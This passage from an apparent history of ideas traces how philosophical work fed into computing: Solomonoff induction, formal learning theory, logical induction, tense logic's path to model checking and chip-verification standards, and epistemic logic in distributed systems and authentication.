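Grue was a more serious problem for Hempel, who had tried to define confirmation by the form of sentences alone. Roughly, on his 1945 definition, a report confirms a generalisation if it implies that the generalisation holds for the things the report mentions. A report of a black raven therefore confirms "all ravens are black". But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form, so a report of 98 green emeralds confirms both.

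Hempel's definition also makes a white shoe confirm that all ravens are black. He accepted this. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a white shoe is an instance of the second sentence. He thought it seemed absurd only because people already know that shoes aren't ravens.

Numbers make the result much less strange. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens and a million other things that aren't black, and the rival hypothesis is that a tenth of the ravens are white. Picking a raven at random and finding it black raises the odds that all ravens are black by about 11%. Picking a non-black thing at random and finding that it isn't a raven raises them by 0.01%. Both observations support the hypothesis, but sampling ravens is a much more efficient way to test it.

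Hempel's definition can't provide that advice because it only determines whether evidence supports a hypothesis, not how strongly. The definition was exact, and philosophers learned a good deal from it about the concept of support, but no technique grew out of it. Carnap's approach at least produced numbers that someone could act on.

### Solomonoff's universal computer

Ray Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s and took Carnap's courses there. According to *Biography and Pictures*, a page on Solomonoff's website, Carnap was trying to work out how to describe the entire universe in one long digital string. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) notes that Solomonoff's first report on his theory, in 1960, cites only Carnap's book.

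Solomonoff's approach to prediction reportedly grew out of a discussion at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. He argued that predicting how a sequence continues was a different kind of problem from those that the computer scientist John McCarthy had in mind. McCarthy asked him to imagine a machine that had printed the sequence so far and kept going, and whether its next output would be a reasonable guess. The discussion got no further, but Solomonoff eventually answered by combining the predictions of every such machine.

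He replaced Carnap's language with a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. A program $p$ is a string of bits with length $\ell(p)$. The prior probability of a sequence $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that $U$ reads before it has printed $x$. $M(x)$ is then the probability that $U$'s output begins with $x$ when coin tosses supply the bits of its program. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $a$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

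Short programs dominate the prediction. Suppose only two programs print 010101. One is 10 bits long and continues the alternation with 0, and the other is 15 bits long and prints 1 next. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-15}$, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability of 0 is 32/33, or about 97%.

In 1978 Solomonoff published a proof that his method converges. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data, which may be random as long as a computer can calculate its probabilities, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. Then

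$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to at most about 693, so the predictions must approach the true probabilities. The proof depends on the fact that $\mu$ is itself in the mixture with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. $M(x)$ can therefore never fall below about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times $\mu(x)$, however long the sequence.

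Solomonoff also had an answer to the problem of choosing a language. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, much as a compiler lets one machine run code written for another. Switching computers therefore changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data, a result known as the invariance theorem.

But the fixed number can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that a suitable choice of computer can give any particular sequence almost any probability. The grue problem therefore returns, because on some computers the program for grue emeralds is shorter than the one for green emeralds, and no observation before the date can distinguish the two hypotheses. Someone using such a computer would expect emeralds to be blue after that date. The convergence theorem guarantees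 only that her predictions would recover afterwards.

Nobody can calculate $M(x)$ exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of $M(x)$ that never fall, but there is no way to tell how far below the true value they remain. The problem is worse for predictions, because each is a ratio of two such estimates, so a longer calculation can raise or lower it.

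### Putnam's diagonal argument and Gold's learners

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown in a 1963 critique of Carnap that no cleverer formula would avoid this. He asked for a method that would eventually pick up every pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer could itself carry out. No method can meet both requirements. For any computable method, one can build a sequence by working out the method's prediction at each step and then choosing a symbol to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never picks up its pattern.

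Carnap's own rule fails on the simple alternating sequence 101010... With $\lambda = 2$ and two symbols, this sequence results from always choosing the symbol the rule makes less probable, and choosing 1 when there is a tie. After the first 1, the rule gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 0. The counts are then equal, so the next symbol is 1, and the pattern repeats. Because the rule ignores the order of the symbols, it never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

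Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable, so the argument applies to every program that approximates it. Philosophers are still working out the limits of computable inductive logics, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026).

Putnam's proof became the basis of formal learning theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The field studies which patterns a learner can eventually get right, even if she never knows that she has succeeded. In 1965, Putnam and E. Mark Gold, then at the RAND Corporation, published closely related papers on computing in the limit in the same journal issue, so Putnam wasn't the only source of the idea.

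In 1967 Gold applied inductive inference to grammar. A learner hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each one. She succeeds if she eventually settles on one correct grammar and never changes it. Gold proved that this can be impossible even for simple collections of languages. Suppose, for example, that the language might be any finite set of sentences or one particular infinite language. A learner who can identify every finite set must at some point guess that she has heard every sentence in the language. A teacher of the infinite language can repeat old sentences until she makes that guess, then add a new one. The teacher can do this forever, so the learner never settles on a grammar. A learner can learn far more if the teacher also labels some sentences as ungrammatical.

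Linguists used the result to argue that children must start with restrictions on the grammars they consider. It also led to practical work. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a method for learning a simple machine's behaviour by querying it, and engineers now use methods based on it to find bugs in communication software.

### What people have built from Solomonoff's idea

The best-established offshoot is the minimum description length principle in statistics. It selects the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and then the data with its help. For example, a curve with more bends takes more bits to describe but leaves smaller errors to list. Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the principle, said he had based it on Solomonoff's work.

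A cruder approach replaces the shortest program with the output of an ordinary file compressor. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) traces many practical methods to this substitution, including the normalised compression distance. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of file $x$, then

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x), C(y))}{\max(C(x), C(y))}$$

Suppose two texts compress to 10 and 12 kilobytes separately. If they compress to 13 kilobytes together, they share a lot and the distance is 0.25. If they compress to 21.5 together, the distance is about 0.96. Researchers have used the measure to group genomes, languages and pieces of music without telling the program anything about the subject.

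These tools have philosophical roots, since Solomonoff set out to repair Carnap's theory, but philosophy may not have been essential. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the idea of shortest-program length in 1963 or 1964 from work on information and randomness, independently of Solomonoff, and Gregory Chaitin also found it independently. Few people seem to have noticed Solomonoff's papers until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968. The universal prior is more clearly Solomonoff's own, and it has been harder to use. According to MIRI's 2013 essay on philosophy and engineering, working approximations existed only for very limited applications.

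In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train the prior into neural networks. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol. A network with unlimited capacity and data would converge to a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor. In practice, larger networks did better. On a simpler family of random sources with a known optimal predictor, the largest transformer matched that predictor. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but they failed on sequences longer than those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that random programs rarely resemble anything people care about.

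*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proved that Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to an imperfect network on average, but not for every source. If a network's expected training loss is within $\eta$ bits of the best possible, its extra prediction error, averaged over all sources, is at most proportional to $\eta$. For a single source $\mu$, the extra error can be as large as $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, up to a constant factor. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a 20-bit source, that is on the order of 10,000, while the exact predictor's total error is at most about 14. This can happen when a network goes wrong only after a rare opening string. Training hardly ever penalises the mistake, but a source that always starts with that string triggers it every time.

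Other researchers use the theory to explain why ordinary training works. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that keeping a network's weights small, a common training technique, approaches the best possible compression as tasks grow more complex.

People disagree about whether the ideal offers any guidance. Solomonoff wrote in 2009, in a summary reprinted in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal if one picks the right universal computer, so advice to approximate it rules nothing out. He would rather researchers ask what assumptions their methods make and when those assumptions hold. His objection is convincing against the ideal as a general recipe, but it has less force against Grau-Moya and colleagues,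 who chose a particular computer and measured the results.

### Logical induction

Solomonoff's theory concerns uncertainty about data, but mathematicians are also uncertain about statements that already follow from what they know. By the laws of probability, a person should be certain today whether the googolth decimal digit of π is a 7, because logic determines the answer. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for reasoners who haven't had time to work out such answers.

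Their *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price for shares in every mathematical statement it considers, and a share pays $1 if its statement is true. The reasoner meets the standard if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This standard is weaker than the one in the sure-loss argument, which forbids every guaranteed loss, including those that would take centuries of calculation to find.

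Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure meets the standard. It follows that the procedure's prices converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the procedure learns to assign them high probability before it has proofs. If no fast program can find a pattern in certain digits of π, its probability that such a digit is a 7 settles at about 10%. In the limit, its beliefs are at least as general as Solomonoff's prior. That doesn't contradict Putnam, because no computer can calculate the limit.

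Nobody uses the procedure to make predictions. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined strategy can't profit, which soon takes more computation than any real computer can do. Faster hardware wouldn't be enough, because the guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. A reasoner can therefore meet the standard and still give absurd probabilities to every statement anyone will ever ask it about.

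## Tense logic and the checking of programs and chips, since 1953

Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction both need more computation than any machine can supply. Tense logic, which grew out of a religious puzzle, has been much more practical to compute with, and engineers now use its descendants to check chip designs.

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior returned throughout his career to the question of how anyone can be free to choose if God already knows what they will do. He thought a precise logic of tense would help. His wife Mary recalled that he woke her one night in 1953 to say he thought one could make such a logic. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi tells the story in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, a history of the ideas that led from Prior's logic to an industrial standard.

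### Prior's tenses and Kripke's tree

Prior wanted "Socrates is sitting" to count as a complete statement, even though it is true at some times and false at others, whereas other logicians would have added a date. He turned the tenses into modal operators. In possible-worlds semantics, the states are moments and the arrows lead from earlier moments to later ones.

- $Fp$: it will at some time be the case that $p$.
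- $Gp$: it will always be the case that $p$.
- $Pp$: it has at some time been the case that $p$.
- $Hp$: it has always been the case that $p$.

The operators combine, so $FPp$ means "it will have been the case that $p$". Jerzy Łoś and Hans Reichenbach had each published a limited logic of time in 1947, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither had thought of using modal operators.

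In *Time and Modality* (1957), Prior took up the view of the ancient logician Diodorus that the possible is whatever is or will be true. He modelled a statement as an endless sequence of trues and falses, one for each moment, and suggested that the resulting logic was the modal system S4. On 3 September 1958 Saul Kripke, then 17 and living in Omaha, wrote to tell him that the logic was not S4. Ploug and Øhrstrøm published the letters in *Branching time, indeterminism and tense logic* (2011).

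Kripke's counterexample was the formula $\Box\Diamond p \lor \Box\Diamond\neg p$, where $\Diamond$ means "now or later" and $\Box$ means "now and always". It holds on any single endless line of time, because the first half is true if $p$ keeps coming back forever, and the second half is true if $p$ stops for good. But it isn't a theorem of S4. Kripke suggested replacing the line with a "tree", in which each moment has several possible successors. Let $p$ mean that a door is open, and suppose a coin toss tomorrow decides whether the door stays locked forever or open forever. The first half of the formula is false today because one branch reaches a moment after which the door is never open, and the second half is false because the other branch reaches a moment after which it is always open.

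Kripke remarked that the tree seemed related to indeterminism. Prior took to it quickly, perhaps partly because he had been working with a similar idea, "the big Y", a year earlier, as Øhrstrøm and González argue in *Prior's big Y and the Idea of Branching Time*.

Prior then developed two accounts of what "will" means on a tree. Aristotle's example was a sea battle that may or may not happen tomorrow. The account Prior named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham treats one branch as the real future, so "there will be a battle tomorrow" is already true or false, even if only God knows which. On the account he named after Peirce, the sentence is true only if there is a battle on every branch. If the matter is still open, neither "there will be a battle tomorrow" nor "there will be no battle tomorrow" is true yet. Prior preferred the second account. It protects free choice, but it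 also means that there is not yet anything for God to know about such choices.

Prior's operators can express that something will happen, but in general they can't express what must happen in the meantime. Hans Kamp added "until" and "since" in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and proved that the enlarged language, which still leaves out dates as Prior wanted, can express everything about a line of time that first-order logic can. First-order logic is the standard logic of "every" and "some", and its statements about time refer to moments and compare them, as in "for every moment $x$ with a request, there is a moment $y$, no earlier than $x$, with a grant". Kamp's theorem covers continuous time as well as the step-by-step time of a computer.

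### Programs that never finish

In the early 1970s, most people who proved programs correct thought of a program as something that takes an input, computes and stops, and they counted it as correct if it always stopped with the right output. But an operating system has no final output, and if it stops, something has usually gone wrong. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), the Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed describing such programs by statements about how they behave as they run. He concentrated on properties that hold throughout a run, such as two processes never using the same file at once, and on events that must eventually follow others, such as a request being granted after it is made.

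Pnueli also explained why these programs need a notion of time. In a simple program that runs from top to bottom, the current line and the loop counters show how far the run has got. A program that cycles forever keeps returning to the same line, so the current line no longer shows how far the run has got. He had earlier tried adding an explicit clock to the logic, but came to think that this was too powerful and hid which features of time a proof needs. He turned to a tense logic in a 1971 textbook by the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart, and kept only the part about the future.

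Pnueli's paper used only "eventually" and "always". Within a few years researchers added "next" and "until", and the language became linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas describe traces, which are endless sequences of moments with a record of which basic statements are true at each one.

- Next $p$ ($Xp$): $p$ is true at the following moment.
- $p$ until $q$ ($p\,U\,q$): $q$ is true now or at some later moment, and $p$ is true at every moment from now until just before then.
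- Eventually $p$ ($Fp$): $p$ is true now or at some later moment.
- Always $p$ ($Gp$): $p$ is true now and at every later moment.

"Every request is eventually granted" then becomes $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{grant})$. Here is a trace of a printer on which nothing happens after moment 3.

| Moment | Request | Grant | $F$ grant | request $\rightarrow F$ grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | true | true |
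| 1 | no | no | true | true |
| 2 | no | yes | true | true |
| 3 | yes | no | false | false |
| 4 onwards | no | no | false | true |

The printer grants the request from moment 0 at moment 2 but never grants the one from moment 3, so the last column contains a "false" and the whole formula is false at moment 0. If the printer had repeated moments 0 to 2 forever, the formula would have been true. Even then, a stricter formula, $G(\text{request} \rightarrow (\text{request}\;U\;\text{grant}))$, would have been false, because it requires the request to stay on until the grant comes, and the request is off at moment 1.

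No one watching the real printer could ever see it break the rule, because the grant might still come at the next moment. Ordinary testing can't settle whether such a property holds, so checking it requires reasoning about whole infinite traces.

### Model checking, step by step

Model checking automates that reasoning for systems with finitely many states. In the 1980s, Vardi, Pierre Wolper and Prasad Sistla developed a method for LTL that uses an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace one moment at a time and moves between a few states of its own. Some of these states are marked as accepting. The mathematician Julius Richard Büchi had worked out a rule for endless traces around 1960, under which the automaton accepts a trace if some way of reading it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

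For the printer, the check goes as follows.

1. Describe the system as states and arrows. The printer starts idle. From idle it can stay idle or go to waiting, where there is a request but no grant. From waiting it can stay there or go to printing, where there is a grant. From printing it goes back to idle.
2. Negate the property. The negation of "every request is eventually granted" is "at some moment there is a request, and from then on there is no grant".
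3. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces for which the negation is true. It starts in a state called "watching", where it can stay whatever it reads. When it reads a request without a grant, it can also move to the accepting state, "ignored". It can stay there only as long as it reads no grant.
4. Run the printer and the automaton side by side. With three printer states and two automaton states, there are at most six combinations.
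5. Look for a loop that the pair can reach from the start and that includes an accepting state.

This example has such a loop, because when the printer is waiting and the automaton is in "ignored", both can stay where they are forever. The loop also shows the bug, which is that the printer can receive a request and never grant it. If the designer removes the arrow from waiting back to itself, no such loop remains, and checking six combinations of states is enough to prove that the printer grants every request on all of its infinitely many traces.

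Step 2 negates the property because negating a formula adds only one symbol. The alternative is to build an automaton for the good traces and then change it to accept only the bad ones, but this can make the automaton exponentially larger.

### Why the cost of the logic mattered

The American logician Alonzo Church stated the basic problem in 1957, twenty years before Pnueli. He proposed describing circuits in classical logic and asked for a way to decide whether a given circuit satisfies a given sentence on every trace. Büchi solved it in principle in 1962 using automata. Vardi notes that neither Church nor Büchi analysed how much computation the solution would take.

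The answer came in 1974, and it was discouraging. The underlying task is satisfiability, which is to find out whether any trace makes a sentence true. For first-order logic over traces, this task is non-elementary. For a sentence of length 3, raising 2 to the power of the length gives 8. Raising 2 to the power of each result then gives 256, followed by a number with 78 digits. A task is non-elementary if no fixed number of such steps gives a limit on the running time that holds for sentences of every length.

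Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem of which this is true. To check a system with $m$ states against a formula of length $n$ takes time of the order of

$$m \cdot 2^{O(n)}$$

LTL and first-order logic can express the same properties of a trace, but they require very different amounts of computation because first-order logic can be far more concise. Translating an LTL formula into first-order logic makes it only moderately longer, while translating in the other direction can produce a formula of non-elementary length. In 1980 the complexity theorist Albert Meyer said that the equivalence made LTL "theoretically uninteresting". He was right that LTL added nothing to what people could express, but its advantage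 was that it required less computation.

LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which by the usual convention makes it intractable. It is usable because the running time is exponential only in the length of the formula, which engineers typically keep short, and grows in proportion to the number of states. The number of states turned out to be the bigger problem, since a circuit with 100 one-bit memory elements can have $2^{100}$ of them, about $10^{30}$. Even so, Edmund Clarke and his students at Carnegie Mellon showed during the 1980s that model checking worked on real designs. By 1990 Clarke and others were handling systems with $10^{20}$ states by representing sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing each state.

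### One future or many

Clarke and Allen Emerson had introduced model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis arrived at it independently. Both pairs used logics of branching time. Clarke and Emerson's logic, CTL, adds "on every future" and "on some future" to the temporal operators. It can express that a system is always able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. LTL can't express this, though it can express some properties that CTL can't. Checking a CTL formula of length $n$ against a system of size $m$ takes time proportional to $mn$, so branching time also seemed to need less computation.

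Leslie Lamport had already pointed out in 1980 that the choice between linear and branching time affects what "sometime" means. On a single line, "sometime $p$" is the same as "not never $p$". On a tree, "not never $p$" requires $p$ to happen in only one future, while someone who promises that $p$ will happen presumably means in all of them. This is close to the disagreement between Prior's two accounts of "will". Lamport thought linear time suited programs with several processes better, because only one sequence of events will actually take place.

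Prior never introduced separate symbols for "on every future" and "on some future". Vardi thinks that a later logic combining CTL and LTL would probably have satisfied Prior and made his two accounts unnecessary. This seems doubtful, because Prior wanted to know which reading of "will" is right, and a notation that can express both doesn't answer that question. An engineer can leave the question open and write down whichever property the design requires.

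Engineers largely settled on linear time over branching time. In a talk titled *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi quoted a 2009 email in which Clarke wrote that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching time.

### Intel, IBM and the standard

Intel began with a feasibility study at its design centre in Haifa in 1990, and by 1995 several of its design projects were using model checking. Vardi joined the work on a new specification language in 1997 and proposed LTL. The Intel team replied that LTL wasn't expressive enough. No LTL formula means "$q$ is true at every second moment, whatever happens in between", for example, and Intel's existing language could express many properties that LTL couldn't.

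Researchers had known about this gap since the early 1980s and had closed it in several ways without increasing the computation that checking required. Vardi offered Intel two of these solutions. One added automata to the formulas, and the other added fixpoints, a device from mathematical logic. The team turned down both because its engineers would find them too hard to use. Then Avner Landver of Intel asked about regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Regular expressions are equivalent to automata, so Intel could have the power it needed in a notation that engineers would accept.

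The resulting language, ForSpec, came out in 2000. It lets an engineer write a pattern of events and a condition that must be true whenever the pattern occurs. For instance, if a "send" is followed by a moment without a "cancel", then "sent" must be true at that moment. The construction came from dynamic logic, another descendant of modal logic, which Vaughan Pratt had proposed for programs in 1976.

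ForSpec also handles clocks and resets, which no philosopher of time had asked for. Different parts of a modern chip run on different clocks, so "next" is ambiguous until the engineer specifies a clock. One part can reset another in the middle of an operation, so the engineer must specify whether an unfinished check counts as passed or failed. Vardi reports that both ideas are intuitively simple but were hard to define exactly.

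In 2000 an industry body called Accellera set out to choose a common language and received four candidates, from Motorola, Intel, Verisity and IBM. IBM's, called Sugar, combined branching time with regular expressions. After fierce arguments, Accellera chose Sugar in 2003 as the base of its Property Specification Language, or PSL, which became an IEEE standard in 2005. Vardi thinks Sugar was chosen for business reasons and that Intel's technical approach prevailed anyway, since PSL is essentially LTL with regular expressions, clocks and resets, plus an optional branching part. He helped design Intel's entry, so IBM's engineers might describe the result differently. PSL's regular expressions were very popular, and SystemVerilog Assertions, another industry standard for stating what a chip should do, is built around the same features.

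Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for turning model checking into a technique that the hardware and software industries widely use. Lamport designed TLA+, a language for engineers who want to check a design before writing the code. He kept the temporal part small and relied on ordinary mathematics for the rest. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used TLA+.

Prior's past tenses mostly disappeared as tense logic was adapted for checking programs and chips. Pnueli left them out because he could manage without them, and industrial languages avoid them because they are awkward to implement. If the past matters, a designer can add a variable that records it, but this can be clumsy. With a past tense, "nobody receives a message that nobody sent" becomes "always, if received, then at some time sent", and some properties need exponentially longer formulas without one. The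 past was essential for Prior because he understood indeterminism as a difference between a settled past and an open future.

The "fall" in the title of Vardi's talk refers to the original notation, not the method. He declared LTL dead and recommended a successor, linear dynamic logic, which replaces LTL's temporal operators with regular expressions. "Always $q$" becomes "after any sequence of moments, $q$". Expressions that run backwards make it possible to refer to the past again. The new logic closes the gap that Intel complained about, and its satisfiability problem is still PSPACE-complete.

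### How much the engineers owed to Prior

PSL and SystemVerilog Assertions are deployed tools. Their descent from tense logic is less clear, because the people who developed program verification knew little about it for most of the 1970s. Astarte's *Tense & temporality* traces an indirect route from tense logic to verification.

In 1974 the British computer scientist Rod Burstall published a method of proving programs correct that used claims of the form "the program will eventually reach this point with this property". He noticed that this amounted to a simple modal logic, but he didn't connect it with Prior. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed Burstall's idea without citing any logicians. Pnueli, working with Nissim Francez, invented his own version of "eventually". While Pnueli was on sabbatical in Pennsylvania, his colleague Saul Gorn showed him a book by Rescher on the logic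 of commands. It didn't help directly, but it led him to Rescher and Urquhart's textbook on temporal logic. His 1977 paper cites that textbook and Kripke, but not Prior. *The Modal Logic of Programs*, by Manna and Pnueli in 1979, explicitly treats possible worlds as program states and the arrows between them as steps of execution.

Others did similar work that had little influence. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes linked their work on artificial intelligence to Prior's tense logic in 1969, but Astarte finds that this had little effect on program verification. In 1975 Fred Kröger in Munich published a logic of programs that drew directly on the logicians' work, but historians often overlook him.

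So Pnueli's version came from philosophy, through a textbook. But Lamport also introduced an "eventually" operator in 1977, without citing any logicians, which suggests that the basic idea would have appeared at about the same time anyway. Model checking could probably have developed without Prior too. Church had posed the problem in classical logic, Büchi's automata came from work on the foundations of arithmetic, and in the 1980s Robert Kurshan independently built a checker that used automata to describe both the system and the property it should have. Intel tried out Kurshan's program in 1990.

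The tense logicians' most distinctive contribution was probably a compact language that people could read and a computer could check with a manageable amount of computation, although they had chosen it for its closeness to ordinary speech. Computer scientists adopted the operators and ignored most of the philosophy, including the question of whether the present is special, which mattered a great deal to Prior. He anticipated the application in 1967, when he wrote that logics of step-by-step time would suit "the working of a digital computer", but there is no sign that this remark led anyone to build one of the tools.

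## Logics of knowledge and belief in computing, since 1962

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka treated "know" as a modal operator in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), as Prior had treated the tenses five years earlier in *Time and Modality*. Hintikka's operator turns "Ann knows that $p$" into $K_{\text{Ann}}\,p$, which is true if $p$ holds in every situation that Ann can't tell apart from the actual one. Suppose she is in a windowless room with a lamp on. The room looks the same to her whether it is rainy or sunny outside, so she doesn't know whether it is raining. She does know that the lamp is on, because it is on in both cases.

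Hintikka wanted to settle questions such as whether someone who knows something must also know that she knows it. About twenty years later, computer scientists applied his definition of knowledge to networks, where each machine has only the messages it sends and receives.

### Common knowledge

Driving on the right is a convention because each driver expects the others to do it, expects them to expect the same of her, and so on. The American philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions this way in 1969 and called the underlying state common knowledge. Aumann gave a mathematical definition in 1976, apparently without having read Lewis. He used it to prove that if two people start with the same probabilities, they can't have common knowledge that they now disagree about the probability of an event.

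Write $E\,p$ for "everyone in the group knows $p$". Then $p$ is common knowledge, $C\,p$, when every level of the following series holds:

$$C\,p = E\,p \;\text{ and }\; EE\,p \;\text{ and }\; EEE\,p \;\text{ and so on}$$

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells a puzzle that shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question.

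The father announced that at least one child was muddy, which both children could already see. But before he spoke, Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she didn't know that Bob knew there was a muddy child. From the announcement, each child learned that the other knew this, and neither could have worked out the answer without it.

### Two generals who can't agree

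The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses applied common knowledge to a problem that the database researcher Jim Gray had described in 1978. Two generals camped on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he will lose. They have not agreed on a plan and can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A would have to acknowledge that too. No number of acknowledgements is enough. The proof assumes only that a general's knowledge depends on his own clock and the messages he has sent and received.

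1. Suppose that some number of messages have arrived by dawn and that the plan is now common knowledge.
2. Take the last message to arrive, and say that it went to B. A has received nothing since. Everything therefore looks to A just as it would if the enemy had captured that messenger and all later ones.
3. If the plan is common knowledge, A knows that it is. Whatever A knows is true in every situation that he can't tell apart from the actual one. So the plan would also be common knowledge if that last message had not arrived.
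4. Repeat the argument for the message before it, swapping the generals if it went to A, until no messages are left. The plan would then be common knowledge even if no messenger had ever got through.
5. But in that case B has never heard of the plan, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Guaranteeing that two generals attack simultaneously requires common knowledge. Under such a guarantee, a general who attacks knows that both are attacking, knows that the other general knows it, and so on through every level. The only safe procedure is therefore one under which neither ever attacks.

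Halpern and Moses acknowledge that Gray's problem already had an impossibility proof that didn't involve knowledge. Their version is more general because it covers any new fact the generals might want to agree on, as well as networks in which every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

Even slight uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. If a message takes either no time or exactly one second to arrive, the sender has to wait a second before she knows that the receiver has it. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. With a perfectly shared clock, a message stamped with its sending time would become common knowledge one second later. But real clocks never agree perfectly, so strictly speaking, people cannot acquire new common knowledge either.

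The practical lesson for a protocol designer is to stop adding acknowledgements and choose a weaker guarantee that is good enough. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, A can send five and attack regardless, and B will hear nothing only once in 100,000 times. If messages always arrive within a known interval, the designer can guarantee that everyone acts within a short time of everyone else. The sites of a distributed database typically record a transaction at slightly different moments, so the designer must make sure nothing goes wrong while their records disagree.

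### Knowing everything that follows

Under Hintikka's definition, Ann knows everything that follows from what she knows, because if $p$ is true in every situation that she can't rule out, so is anything that follows from $p$. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and many thought it disqualified the logic as an account of human knowledge. Hintikka replied, roughly, that if someone denies a consequence of what she knows, other people can correct her using only what she already accepts. That is true, but it describes what she is committed to rather than what she knows, and Strawson could have complained that this changes the subject.

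The idealisation that agents see every consequence of their evidence did little harm in network design, because the designer does the reasoning. In Halpern and Moses's usage, a processor knows that a packet has arrived if the packet has arrived in every possible run of the system that would look the same to that processor. The processor doesn't have to compute or be aware of anything. This helps in proofs of impossibility, since if two generals who see every consequence of their evidence can't coordinate, generals who miss some of those consequences can't either. The definition is less useful to someone building a working protocol, who has to find a fast way for the processor to draw the conclusion.

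Logical omniscience, the assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know, is useless in cryptography. An encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper who had both would know that text.

Researchers in distributed computing use the logic of knowledge to prove what a network can't do, and Cynthia Dwork and Moses used it to design agreement protocols that finish as early as possible whatever pattern of crashes occurs. The software that runs networks, however, contains no $K$ operators. The debt to philosophy is well documented, because Halpern and Moses cite Hintikka and describe their definition as closely related to his. But Aumann's independent definition and the earlier proof about the generals suggest that the central results would have come without Hintikka.

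### Beliefs about keys

Before two computers can exchange secrets, each needs to establish who the other is, and they usually need to agree on a fresh key. They do this through a short series of messages called an authentication protocol. Such protocols look simple and are notoriously easy to get wrong. In 1989, Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, proposed a way to check them by tracking what each party is entitled to believe after each message. They avoided omniscience by giving a short list of rules and counting only what those rules yield. Three of the rules say, roughly:

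- If Bob believes that he shares a key with the server and nobody else, and he receives a message encrypted with it, he may believe that the server once sent that message.
- If he also believes that the message is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, he may believe that the server still stands by it.
- If he believes that the server is an authority on the matter, he may believe the message himself.

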